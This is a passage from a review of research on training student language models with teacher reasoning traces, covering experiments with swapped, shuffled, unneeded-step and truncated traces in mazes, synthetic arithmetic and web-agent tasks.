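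| Training data | Small model, familiar | Small model, corridor | Qwen3-8B, familiar | Qwen3-8B, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths alone | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Small models trained on swapped traces, each describing the wrong maze, did as well as those trained on traces describing the right one. On looser, cave-like mazes they did much better, with 89 percent accuracy against 56 percent. None of the traces produced by the models trained on swapped traces was valid for the maze being solved. Further reinforcement learning raised the swapped model's accuracy on familiar mazes to 99.5 percent, but it still produced no valid traces.

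The swapped models may do better partly because correct traces are hard to write. Among models trained on the cave-like mazes, 31 percent of the correct-trace model's traces contained malformed lines, compared with 4 percent of the swapped model's. Such mistakes will worsen the performance of a model that relies on its trace, but not of one that has learned to ignore an irrelevant trace.

It is less clear why irrelevant traces help at all. They may let the model do more computation before it answers. They may also teach a model trained from scratch how a grid fits together, since every line names a cell and its distances. Removing the trace from a model already trained on swapped traces would help separate these explanations. Its accuracy would stay high if the traces had taught it about grids, and fall if they had provided extra computation. Valmeekam and colleagues instead emphasise consistency.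 When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100 percent. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), by members of the same group, also calls on researchers to stop treating traces as thought.

The results for Qwen3-8B make it doubtful that any of this carries over to distilled students, which also start from pretrained models. On familiar mazes, training on swapped traces raised accuracy from 1.3 percent to 98 percent, but training on paths alone raised it just as much, so the swapped traces added nothing. Correct traces added 21 points on the corridor mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues still consider the Qwen3-8B results largely consistent with the others because accuracy rose so much with swapped traces. They note that the model may have been exposed to mazes before and needed only to learn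 the answer format. That explains why paths alone worked, but not why correct traces worked better. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) also reports that, in synthetic school arithmetic, a model trained on swapped traces falls far behind as problems require more operations.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a similar test with pretrained models on questions about short texts. One question is where a man worked while he was also at Haigazian University. A correct trace gives the relation between the two jobs ("during") and quotes the fact that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives a different relation and a different job. The final answer in the training data was always right.

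Correct traces produced the more accurate student in four of the seven combinations of student and question set, and incorrect traces did in the other three. On the questions about overlapping events, the Qwen student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 64 percent after training on incorrect traces and 53 percent after training on correct ones. The largest student, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 79 percent after training on incorrect traces and 82 percent after training on correct ones.

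These tasks are a poor test of the value of reasoning because the students mostly didn't need any. Training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of the seven combinations. The traces were also only about 34 to 85 tokens long, and the incorrect ones may have been informative. A model that always names a wrong fact in effect rules that fact out, and it can do this reliably only if it has some idea which fact is right. The two small students trained on wrong facts also still named the right one in 57 and 74 percent of their traces about overlapping events, so either the scoring was lenient or the training did not have its intended effect.

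Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether trace accuracy and answer accuracy were related in the students trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant relation and concluded that the two are independent. A non-significant result can't establish independence, particularly for students that rarely write a fully correct trace. The experiment does show that a student can answer correctly after writing something false, so a correct answer is poor evidence of a valid trace.

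### Text that is natural to the student

Closeness might explain why models often learn better from solutions written by a model than from solutions written by people. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small base models on human solutions, on solutions by a larger model (Gemma-2-27B) that reached the right answer, and on solutions by the same larger model that reached a wrong answer. On school arithmetic, a student with 2 billion parameters scored 29 percent after training on human solutions, 38 percent after correct model solutions and 40 percent after wrong ones. On competition mathematics, the scores were 17, 23 and 19 percent, in the same order. Each score is the best reached at any point in training, so all are somewhat inflated.

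At the start of training, the student's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions to the competition problems and 0.57 to 0.58 on both kinds of model solution. Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that the model solutions are easier to learn from. They also note that a solution with a wrong answer often contains mostly sound reasoning. They checked ten such solutions by Gemma by hand and found that six had only minor problems. Of ten with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed.

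One of the flawed solutions is to a problem that asks how many four-course programmes include English and at least one of two mathematics courses, algebra and geometry. Three programmes include both mathematics courses, three include only algebra and three include only geometry, for a total of nine. Gemma also added 3 + 3 + 3, but it described all three groups as programmes with two mathematics courses, and so counted the same three programmes three times. Because its total is still nine, a filter for correct answers would keep this solution.

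To test the effect of closeness directly, the team had Gemma paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 17 to 20 percent for the small student and from 30 to 37 percent for one with 9 billion parameters. The larger student did better with the paraphrases than with Gemma's own correct solutions. But the paraphrases were hardly closer to the student than the originals were. By the reported figures, they reduced its average loss by only about 0.03 per token, roughly a tenth of the gap between human and model solutions. Something else about the rewording, such as clearer transitions between steps, may have helped more.

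A further experiment shows that content matters as well as closeness. Gemma wrote solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They were about as natural to the small student as Gemma's correct ones, with a starting loss of 0.59. The student solved 12 percent of the problems before any training, 8 percent after training on the wrong solutions, and 23 percent after training on the correct ones. Content also mattered in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Students scored 34 to 38 percent after training on correct Countdown solutions and 16 to 21 percent after training on wrong ones.

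Other work supports a moderate role for closeness. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that the strongest teachers often did not produce the best students. DeepSeek-R1 was a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and traces from an unrelated model family often gave worse results. The paper found no simple rule for matching a student to a teacher. Closeness must also have a limit, since a student learns nothing from text it would have written anyway. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found slightly more useful corrections where teacher and student disagreed, though the correlations were only 0.02 to 0.04.

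### Extra tokens as room to compute

Filler text is the cleanest way to test whether length alone helps, because it has no relevant content. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites experiments by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions that require three linked facts. Earlier commercial models had gained nothing from rows of full stops. The benefit levels off and then declines when the filler gets very long. Meaningless tokens can help some very large models, but these results are not evidence that they help a student with a few billion parameters.

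The evidence from ordinary traces is harder to interpret. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that for R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, accuracy rises with the length of the trace up to a point and then falls. Correct traces are shorter on average than incorrect ones, but models also write more on problems they find hard. Bhambri and colleagues trained students on R1's long traces, summaries, explanations and their own short traces. All but one of the students did best with the long traces, but these differed from the others in much more than length. Shuffling the traces in Li and colleagues' study removed their benefit without changing their length, which suggests that extra tokens alone do little for a distilled student. Hu and colleagues likewise interpreted their students' longer output as a rigid habit of style.

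### Useless as an argument, useful as computation

If any of these mechanisms is at work, a step that adds nothing to the argument need not be a case of overimitation. Suppose a student does equally well with a recheck or with unrelated text of the same length, but worse without either. The recheck then helps only through its length. A reader would call it pointless, but writing it is not overimitation, because it helps the student, whereas the bolt on the puzzle box did nothing for the child. Length explains only why the student benefits from writing something there; it writes a recheck rather than some other text because the teacher did.

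The maze models suggest a case that is harder to classify. If search traces helped mainly as practice, training on them was worthwhile, but the trained model may gain nothing by continuing to write them. Only the later repetition would then resemble overimitation.

The closeness explanation gives the least reason to suspect overimitation. The student already wrote the steps that come naturally to it before distillation, so those steps will show little copying excess. The teacher's habits that are most foreign to the student could show a large excess, and under this explanation they are also the most likely to make training harder.

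A reader can't tell from a trace which case applies, because they can follow the argument but can't see the computation behind it, much as the chimpanzees couldn't see the barrier inside the opaque box. The repeated solutions in the golf-ball trace look useless. To show that they are useless to a student that has learned to write them, a researcher would have to find that the student's accuracy stays the same both when unrelated text replaces them and when they are deleted.

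## A test in which every step can be checked

It is much easier to tell whether a step is needed when a program wrote the problem and recorded which quantities depend on which. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built such a program, iGSM, in *Physics of Language Models*. It generates school-style math word problems along with their solutions. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, by Ratish Puduppully and colleagues (September 2026), used iGSM to train small models on solutions with and without unneeded steps. This comes closer to a direct test of overimitation than any experiment described so far, although the models learned from a program's traces rather than a teacher model's.

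### The manatees in the salt marsh

Here is one of the program's problems, in plainer English:

Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea. Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does each salt marsh have?

An ileum is part of the small intestine, and the program makes no attempt at realistic biology. It also works modulo 23, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so 21 + 18 makes 16 instead of 39. This keeps the numbers small, so a model's mistakes come mostly from choosing the wrong quantities and not from long multiplication. The solution has five steps:

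| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Glands per manatee | same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The program stores each problem as a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity calculated from it. Following the arrows backwards from the question leads to the five quantities in the table. The walruses are a distractor, and no arrow connects them to the rest. The last two quantities don't appear in the first four sentences. Computing them requires knowing that ilea and glands are organs, and that the marsh's total is a product. The problem counts as five operations, one for each row of the table.

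With the graph, a second program can check a model's trace step by step. The trace is valid if it passes four checks:

1. It defines every name before using it.
2. Each step uses exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right.
4. The last step defines the quantity in the question.

The second check requires a step to use the right quantity, even if another quantity has the same value. For example, manatees per marsh and glands per manatee are both 21, so a step that adds manatees instead of glands to ilea gets the right number of organs but still fails. The checks do not cover which operation combines the inputs, so a few valid traces end in a wrong answer.

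A minimal trace computes only the quantities needed to answer the question. A trace that also mentions the two walruses is still valid, but it isn't minimal.

### Models that learn only from the program

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 51 million problems with up to 15 operations. The models differed only in the traces that came with the problems. The team tested each model on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty, including problems with 20 to 23 operations, longer than any in training.

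Because these models had no earlier training, every habit in their traces must come from the program's examples. They have no earlier checkpoint from which to measure a copying excess, but a model trained on minimal traces can serve as the comparison. The unneeded steps in the traces are all calculations of irrelevant quantities, like the total number of boxes in the pencil problem, with no hesitation or rechecking.

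### Do the models copy unneeded steps?

In the copying experiment, one model trained on minimal traces and another on full traces, which compute every quantity in the problem in a random order that respects the arrows. A third trained on a mixture of 90 percent full traces and 10 percent minimal ones. These are the results on new problems with 15 operations:

| Training traces | Unneeded quantities per trace | Minimal traces, all problems | Minimal traces, problems with something to leave out |
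|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.00 | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 90% full, 10% minimal | 1.20 | 73.9% | about 58% |
| Full | 2.45 | 40.2% | about 4% |

The last column is an estimate from the team's figures. On average, the model trained on full traces computed 2.45 of the 2.66 unneeded quantities in a problem. Its minimal share of 40 percent comes almost entirely from the 37.8 percent of problems that contain no unneeded quantity, for which any correct trace is minimal.

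The same correction matters for longer problems. At 23 operations, 60.0 percent of problems have nothing to leave out, so the rise in the model's minimal share to 60.9 percent doesn't show that it became more selective as the problems got harder.

This is the clearest evidence so far for part of the view that models copy form without function. The loss explains why a model reproduces unneeded steps on its training problems, but these models also wrote them on new problems, with no demonstration to follow. The model trained on minimal traces shows that the problem text contains enough information for a network of this size to tell needed quantities from unneeded ones. This information only partly substitutes for the transparent wall of the puzzle box, because the model trained on full traces never needed to learn the distinction, whereas children already know something about barriers when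 they first see the box.

### Why a few minimal traces had such a large effect

The model trained on the mixed set seems somewhat selective. Nine in ten of its training traces were full, but on problems with unneeded steps to leave out, it wrote a minimal trace more than half the time. A student that only fits its data should write unneeded steps about as often as the data contain them.

That prediction only holds if the model draws its words at random from its probabilities. Puduppully and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next token, which can hide a pattern that is common in the training data. Suppose a problem has two needed and two unneeded quantities, which can come in any order before the final step. Of 100 training traces, 90 compute all four quantities and 10 compute only the needed two. The minimal traces make a needed quantity the most likely choice for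 each of the first two steps. On average, 15 of the 90 full traces also begin with both needed quantities, and 7.5 of these continue with each unneeded quantity. All 10 minimal traces go on to the final step, so that is the most likely continuation, and a model that fitted these data perfectly would write a minimal trace every time.

The 58 percent is therefore not evidence that the model judged which steps were useful. Random sampling would give a fairer comparison with the training data.

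Another iGSM experiment, from a companion paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, shows the same effect more strongly. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) put mistakes into the training traces. The program sometimes began a sentence by naming a quantity that could not yet be computed, then added a marker to withdraw it. When each sentence had a 20 percent chance of a mistake, a long training trace contained several, but the trained models made fewer than 0.3 of these withdrawn mistakes per problem. When the chance was 50 percent, they made two to four. The mistakes in the training traces were spread over many quantities, so a correct step usually remained the most probable choice.

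Including mistakes in the training traces also improved accuracy. In one set of problems with 23 operations, it rose from 78 percent with error-free traces to 94 percent with a 50 percent chance of mistakes, for the same number of training tokens. The model learned something from steps that it rarely wrote itself. The view that steps help through practice would predict this, whereas one would expect the opposite pattern from overimitation.

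This benefit depended on when the models saw the mistakes. In models already trained on error-free solutions, low-rank adaptation, the light form of fine-tuning that Kim and colleagues used, did not produce the benefit, but fine-tuning all the parameters did, given enough data. This may be one reason the small students in Kim's study learned to write "wait" without becoming more accurate, though they differed from the iGSM models in many other ways.

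### What the unneeded quantities do to accuracy

Full traces made the models less accurate on problems with 15 and 20 operations but more accurate on the longest ones, with 23. Puduppully and colleagues trained two models of each kind with the same recipe:

| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, two runs | 98.8%, 99.1% | 83.3%, 81.3% | 58.0%, 47.3% |
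| Full, two runs | 86.5%, 90.1% | 75.3%, 78.2% | 68.7%, 67.0% |

Full traces are longer, which likely explains the gain at 23 operations. A model trained on them has practised writing traces about as long as the hardest problems require, even though none of its training problems needed more than 15 operations. If this explanation is right, the irrelevant quantities were useful for training even though they contributed nothing to the answers. The gap of 9 to 21 points is large, but its exact size is uncertain because two runs of the minimal recipe differ by more than 10 points.

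These figures are training effects. The team did not measure the step effect of a computed walrus.

### Asking about something else

Ye and colleagues had interpreted minimal traces differently. They trained their models only on minimal traces and found that the models hardly ever computed an unneeded quantity, even on problems longer than any in training. A model could also reach the answer by computing everything it can, so they took the short solutions as a sign that the model plans, working out which quantities it needs before it writes the first step.

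They supported this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal state. On one set of problems, a probe could predict with 95 to nearly 100 percent accuracy whether a given quantity was needed, using the model's state at the end of the question, before it had written anything.

The copying experiment weakens the argument based on short solutions, because the models wrote minimal traces only when their training data contained some. Puduppully and colleagues also point out that every training question asks about the last quantity in the graph, on which no other quantity depends. A model that simply computed towards that quantity would look as if it were choosing the steps needed to answer the question.

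Two tests can separate these possibilities. In the first, the team enlarged the problems, typically to include 6 to 11 irrelevant sentences, but kept the question about the end of the chain. The model trained on minimal traces computed an unneeded quantity in only about 1 percent of its correct solutions. In the second, the team kept the text of a problem but changed the question to a different, randomly chosen quantity. In the manatee problem, for example, the new question might be how many salivary glands each manatee has, which makes both organ totals unneeded.

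The new questions raised the share of correct solutions that included an unneeded quantity from 0.4 to 3.7 percent on ordinary problems generated with 20 operations, and from 1.3 to 9.6 percent on the enlarged ones. Between 89 and 97 percent of these unneeded quantities were on the chain to the old question, although only 18 to 28 percent of the unneeded quantities the model could have added were on that chain. In one sample 15-step trace, the model correctly counted the animals in an aviary, but four of the steps were part of a calculation about a fish's bones.

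Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality fails under this test and reflects how the questions are posed. The first claim is too strong, because more than 90 percent of the correct traces were still minimal, and a model that always ran to the end of the old chain would have padded far more of them. Ye's team had reported similar figures for re-asked questions and acknowledged the extra steps. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these models select quantities according to the question, but less reliably when the question departs from the pattern they trained on, and short traces alone are weak evidence of planning.

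Of the unneeded quantities that Ye and colleagues' models computed, the probe had marked between 51 and 84 percent as needed, depending on the type of problem. If the probe is right, these extra steps may come from errors like the mistakes about cause that Lyons and colleagues attributed to children. But the team trained the probe on problems where the needed quantities are exactly the ones that appear in the solution, so it may only detect which quantities the model is about to write.

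### Connected and unconnected extras

The model almost never computed the walruses, though it sometimes computed organ totals that the new question didn't need. This looks much like the experiment in which children copied a useless action on a joined puzzle object but not on a separate one. Both the model and the children tended to leave out steps with no visible connection to the goal. The comparison is an inference, since Puduppully's team does not discuss children.

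The comparison with the children is also weaker than it first appears, because the children had watched an adult perform the useless action on the separate half. The model trained on minimal traces had never been shown a solution that computed an unconnected quantity, so it had no such step to copy.

The model trained on full traces is the closer counterpart to the children, because it did see unconnected quantities computed. It computed more than nine tenths of the unneeded quantities available to it, so it can hardly have skipped the unconnected ones. In this respect, the models copied less selectively than the children.

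### Traces from other problems and garbled traces

Puduppully and colleagues also damaged the traces themselves. For swapped traces, they paired each training problem with the trace of a different problem but kept the correct answer. For shuffled traces, they scrambled the words and symbols in the opening sentences into one unreadable block and left the remaining sentences intact. Another model trained on answers alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

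| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and minimal | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

No model trained on swapped or shuffled traces wrote a valid trace. The scores near 15 percent mean very little, because a model that always answered 0 would do about as well. A zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero, so zero results are common when there are only 23 numbers.

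The model with swapped traces scored 82 percent and the model without traces scored 88 percent, so the swapped traces gave no benefit and may have done some harm. The 82 percent is therefore not evidence that a trace can help whatever it contains. Nearly half of the test problems have four operations or fewer, and a model can solve almost all of those without writing anything. The gap was wider on problems with 11 operations, where the model with swapped traces scored 30 percent and the model without traces scored 49 percent.

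In one sample trace, the swapped model was asked how many bones a shark has. It wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. For an unrelated problem about newts and skinks, it wrote the same three lines with different letters and was right again. This supports the view that models can copy the form of reasoning without its function, since the model had learned to write text that resembled a trace but contributed nothing to its answers.

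The small maze models that Valmeekam and colleagues tested did far better with swapped traces than with none. Puduppully's team suggests that the two tasks become hard in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes had different layouts, but the grid size stayed the same. Longer iGSM problems require more calculations in sequence, and a model can do only so many without writing down the results.

The shuffled traces are better evidence that text can help a model without making sense to a reader. With 30 percent of the sentences shuffled, the model solved 75 percent of the problems with 15 operations, three times as many as the model without traces. A second training run gave 69 percent.

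In one sample, for example, the trace opens with a jumble of words, equals signs and numbers. The readable part then uses the correct values, 13 and 22, for two quantities that no readable sentence has defined. The model must have worked them out before or during the jumble. Since the model without traces solved 98 percent of problems with five operations, the shuffled model could plausibly do the first few steps internally and write out only the rest. If so, most of the benefit comes from the readable steps, and their content matters.

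The results from fully shuffled traces are evidence against length as an explanation. These traces contain the same words and symbols as valid traces, so they give the model just as much room to compute, but the model trained on them did worse than the one trained without traces. This may be partly because models trained on heavily shuffled traces often failed to stop writing on long problems.

At 15 operations, valid traces raise accuracy from 25 to 99 percent. This comparison is the most telling evidence that students depend on the steps a solution needs, but it doesn't test whether they also depend on unneeded ones.

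### Right answers after invalid traces

Even the model trained only on valid, minimal traces sometimes reached the right answer by an invalid route. Puduppully and colleagues counted how often this happened as the problems got longer:

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 4,096 | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Of these, with an invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
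| Share with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

Valmeekam et al. and Bhambri et al. reported that models can give correct answers after false traces, but much of their evidence came from models trained on wrong traces. In this test, every training trace was valid, and nothing in the training rewarded a model for hiding its work.

About half of the 750 invalid traces have visible defects, such as a symbol that the trace never defined. The other 384 have no visible defects and their arithmetic is correct, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the fault. For example, one problem sets the size of a stork's thalamus at 7 more than the number of an owl's organs, but the model adds 7 to the number of the owl's cells. The organ and cell counts are both 0, so the answer is still correct.

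Coincidences like this explain most of the cases. Of the 377 traces at 23 operations whose main fault was a wrong input, 234 used an input that happened to lead to the right value, and 119 later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Working modulo 23 makes both common. In ordinary arithmetic, with larger numbers and fewer zeros, a wrong input would more often produce a wrong answer. The rise from 0.5 to 31.6 percent therefore shows that these models lose track of the problem as it gets longer, but it is a poor estimate of how often a correct answer would come with an invalid trace elsewhere.

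The share of correct answers with invalid traces also depends on how good the model is. In Ye's original study, the model gave both a right answer and a valid trace on 76.8 percent of problems with 23 operations, compared with 39.7 percent here, so at most about 23 percent of its correct answers had invalid traces. But when Puduppully's team trained their model for twice as long, the share fell only slightly, from about 32 to 29 percent.

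This result gives some support to the view that models copy form without function, because the model kept writing well-formed steps after it stopped following the problem. But the steps were still useful, since at 23 operations the model answered 58 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 18 percent for the model without traces.

### What a test with a teacher and a student would need

To repeat the test with distilled models, researchers would first run a pretrained student on the problems before distillation, to see how many unneeded quantities it already computes. iGSM can be adapted for such a test. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained models similar problems with up to 15 added distractors and scored their steps automatically. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 30,000 examples.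 After training on problems without distractors, it solved 82 percent of such problems with every step correct, but only 36 percent of problems with distractors. After training on problems with distractors, whose solutions ignored them, it solved 73 percent of problems with distractors. A pretrained model of roughly student size can therefore learn from examples to leave out irrelevant steps, so it is suitable for a copying test.

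Checking a teacher's trace is harder. Yang and colleagues could score steps automatically because they showed each pretrained model five worked examples in a fixed format. Imposing such a format on a real teacher would suppress the habits under study, such as trying a second method or writing "let me check". The researchers would instead need a tool that matches free-form sentences to quantities in the graph, and they would have to measure its error rate by hand on a sample. They would also have to change the rules for a valid trace, because the iGSM checker treats a second definition of the same quantity as an error and could therefore fail a trace that rechecked a correct result.

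To measure the effect of training, the researchers would train several students on the teacher's traces with the unneeded steps and several on the traces without them, because two runs of the same recipe differed by more than 10 points at 23 operations. Some questions should be about quantities in the middle of the chain, so that a student that computes the whole chain takes steps the answer doesn't need. The students should sample their words at random, for the reason the mixed training set illustrates. Using ordinary arithmetic, or problems without zeros, would make a wrong step less likely to lead to a right answer.

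The researchers would also have to measure the step effect of the unneeded quantities in both the teacher and the student, because extra ones in the student's traces would count as overimitation only if they helped neither model.

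## Training on selected, shortened or altered steps

If the unneeded steps in a student's traces are only habits, removing them from the training data should not hurt the student's performance and might improve it. Researchers have mostly made cruder changes to the data, giving some words more weight than others, discarding half of each trace, or showing the teacher the answer before it wrote the trace.

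### Finding the steps that decide the answer

Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that only about 4.7 percent of a typical trace affects the conclusion. They collected ChatGPT's traces on a set of hard reasoning tasks and had it write a second version of each, with similar steps but a different conclusion. If the original answer was wrong, they gave ChatGPT the right answer and had it try again. If the original was right, they used examples of paired traces to get it to make a mistake. They then compared the two texts by minimum edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. They call the segments that differ "key reasoning steps".

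In one problem, two magenta and three silver phone chargers lie on the floor, and someone removes everything magenta. The correct trace ends with three chargers remaining. The wrong one starts with the same counts but then has "2 silver" chargers left.

The student, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, first trained on whole correct traces. In a second stage it trained only on the segments that differ, with the loss

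L = −α Σ log p(y⁺ₜ) + β Σ log p(y⁻ₜ)

where the first sum runs over tokens that only the correct trace contains, the second over tokens that only the wrong trace contains, α is 1 and β is 0.025. Training makes the first group more likely and, much more gently, the second group less likely. Dai and colleagues report that this beat ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and new tasks. Pairs that differed by a logical error helped more than pairs that differed by a factual or arithmetical one.

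The 4.7 percent is the average share of text that differs within a pair, not the share that affects the answer. It is small partly because the prompts led ChatGPT to write similar traces. Shared text can be essential, such as the count of chargers, which both traces need to reach a conclusion. Some of the text that differs is also unneeded. Only the correct trace mentions that there are five chargers in total, which the question doesn't ask, so the method treats those words as part of a key step. The students also never had to do without the other 95 percent, because they had already learned to write it in the first stage.

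Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, looked instead for text that misleads the student. They took problems that a teacher solved and a student got wrong, and measured how strongly each model's loss depended on each token. After rescaling both sets of values to run from 0 to 1, they computed

Δᵢ = g_teacher(i) − g_student(i)

where g is the size of the gradient at token i. A very low Δ means that the token matters a lot to the student and little to the teacher. If both models answered correctly once such tokens were gone, the team counted them as distracting and trained the student on both the intact and the shortened text.

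For a Llama student with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 50.3 percent with ordinary distillation and 51.9 percent with this method, which deleted text only from the problem. A variant that also deleted misleading text from earlier in the response reached 53.2 percent, although for two smaller students the extra gain was only 0.3 and 0.5 points. Deleting the same number of tokens at random lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks, so the choice of tokens matters. But even in the variant, the deletions changed what the student read before it continued, and it still trained on intact responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether a student does better if it never learns to write the distracting steps.

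### Training on half of each trace

In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) joined each problem, trace and worked solution into one sequence and trained students on the first part of it, varying the share from a tenth to the whole. Most of the traces came from DeepSeek-R1, while two Qwen3 models served as teachers, supplying their probabilities for every token. Accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions rose as students trained on more of each sequence, then levelled off. On average, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters that trained on the first half of each sequence reached 91 percent of the accuracy of those that trained on all of it. Smaller students learned little, however much of each sequence they trained on.

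In the largest of the five training sets, the first half of a sequence contains the problem and about 59 percent of the trace. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to find where each trace first derives the correct answer, which was near the middle of the sequence on average. Much of the text after that point checks, tidies or restates the work. They conclude that student models learn most from the early text. If so, the repeated checks after the answer, which are the closest thing in these traces to useless steps, contribute rather little.

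Their detailed results fit another explanation at least as well. The last column here averages the figures they report for three pairs of teacher and student on two competitions:

| Training set | Examples | Where the answer first appears | Share of full score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts | 40,000 | 43% | 97% |
| Nemotron | 16,000 | 56% | 93% |
| Synthetic-1 | 16,000 | 41% | 90% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 8,000 | 42% | 91% |
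| SkyT1 | 8,000 | 54% | 84% |

Students lost less with Nemotron than with Synthetic-1, even though half a Nemotron sequence usually stops short of the answer. If the useful text ended where the answer first appears, they should have lost most with Nemotron and least with Synthetic-1. The number of examples predicts the loss somewhat better than the position of the answer does, perhaps because a student with 40,000 examples has more text than it needs. The five training sets differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't settle what determines the loss.

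The 91 percent is also a share of the final score, not of the improvement, so it includes problems the students could solve before training. Shortening the sequences seems to reduce accuracy more under plain supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use the teacher's probabilities. In the one combination Chen and colleagues tested this way, halving the sequences lowered accuracy from 18.2 to 13.4 percent on AIME 2024 and from 20.0 to 16.0 percent on AIME 2025. The student kept 74 and 80 percent of the scores it reached with full sequences, compared with 86 and 88 percent when it also had the teacher's probabilities.

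Training on the second half of each sequence worked far worse, with the same number of tokens. But the second half omits the problem and starts partway through the reasoning. A student model might still learn something from the later steps if it were given the earlier ones as context.

### Cutting off a thought

Shortening the reasoning did much more damage in a study of web agents, which are models that operate websites. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 student with 9 billion parameters on 2,322 successful runs by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. At each step of a run, the teacher wrote a passage of reasoning, about 1,000 characters long on average, and then an action such as a click. The table shows how many of 381 tasks on WebArena, a collection of test websites, the student completed:

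| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.0% |
| Full reasoning | 41.5% |
| No reasoning, actions only | 33.6% |
| Reasoning cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Reasoning cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |

Most of the benefit of training came from the reasoning. Without it, the student gained 2.6 points instead of 10.5. Truncated reasoning was no better than none and probably worse. The student trained without reasoning beat the one trained on reasoning cut to 500 characters by 10 tasks, which chance could easily produce, but it beat the one trained on 250 characters by 26. The amount of text can't explain this order, because the student that saw no reasoning trained on the least text.

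Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to stop mid-thought, which may be worse than learning to act without writing anything. That would also explain why truncation harmed Chen and colleagues' students less. Their training sequences ended at the cut, so they never included an answer after an unfinished argument, whereas the web agent's training data had an action after every truncated thought.

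Removing a useless step is different from making either cut. Suppose the teacher's trace for the pencil problem had begun with the useless sum: "17 + 9 = 26 boxes altogether. 17 × 24 = 408 pencils." Without the sum, the argument is still complete. Keeping only the first half would keep the sum and drop the product, leaving nothing to support the answer, 408. A student trained on many such traces would learn to write a useless line and then guess. The web-agent results are therefore good evidence that a student needs complete reasoning, but not that it needs every step in it.

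Another of Lù and Reddy's results may show the reverse problem, a teacher leaving out steps that the student needs. When they let Gemini 3 Pro think for longer, its visible reasoning did not get longer, and a student trained on those runs completed only 24.4 percent of the tasks. They suspect that the teacher did more of its reasoning in hidden text and wrote down a summary. If they are right, the summary was enough for the teacher to act on but did not teach the student well. They did not test this directly, and the two sets of runs may differ in other ways.

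### When the teacher already knows the answer

A trace can be complete, end in the right answer and still make the student worse. When a teacher fails to solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. The resulting traces pass any filter for correct answers. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 mathematics problems, once without the answer and once with it. They kept only correct traces and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

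Before this training, the model scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. It scored 95.1 percent after training on its ordinary traces and 78.9 percent, 16.2 points lower, after training on the traces it wrote with the answer in view. The gap was 4.9 points on school arithmetic and 27.2 points on AIME problems.

Most of the damage came from asking the model to reason towards a known result, and seeing the answer did little harm by itself. When Lee and colleagues told the model to derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the student scored 90.7 percent. That recovers nearly 12 of the 16.2 points, a little more than the two-thirds they report. With two more neutral instructions and the answer still in view, the student scored 93.7 and 94.3 percent.

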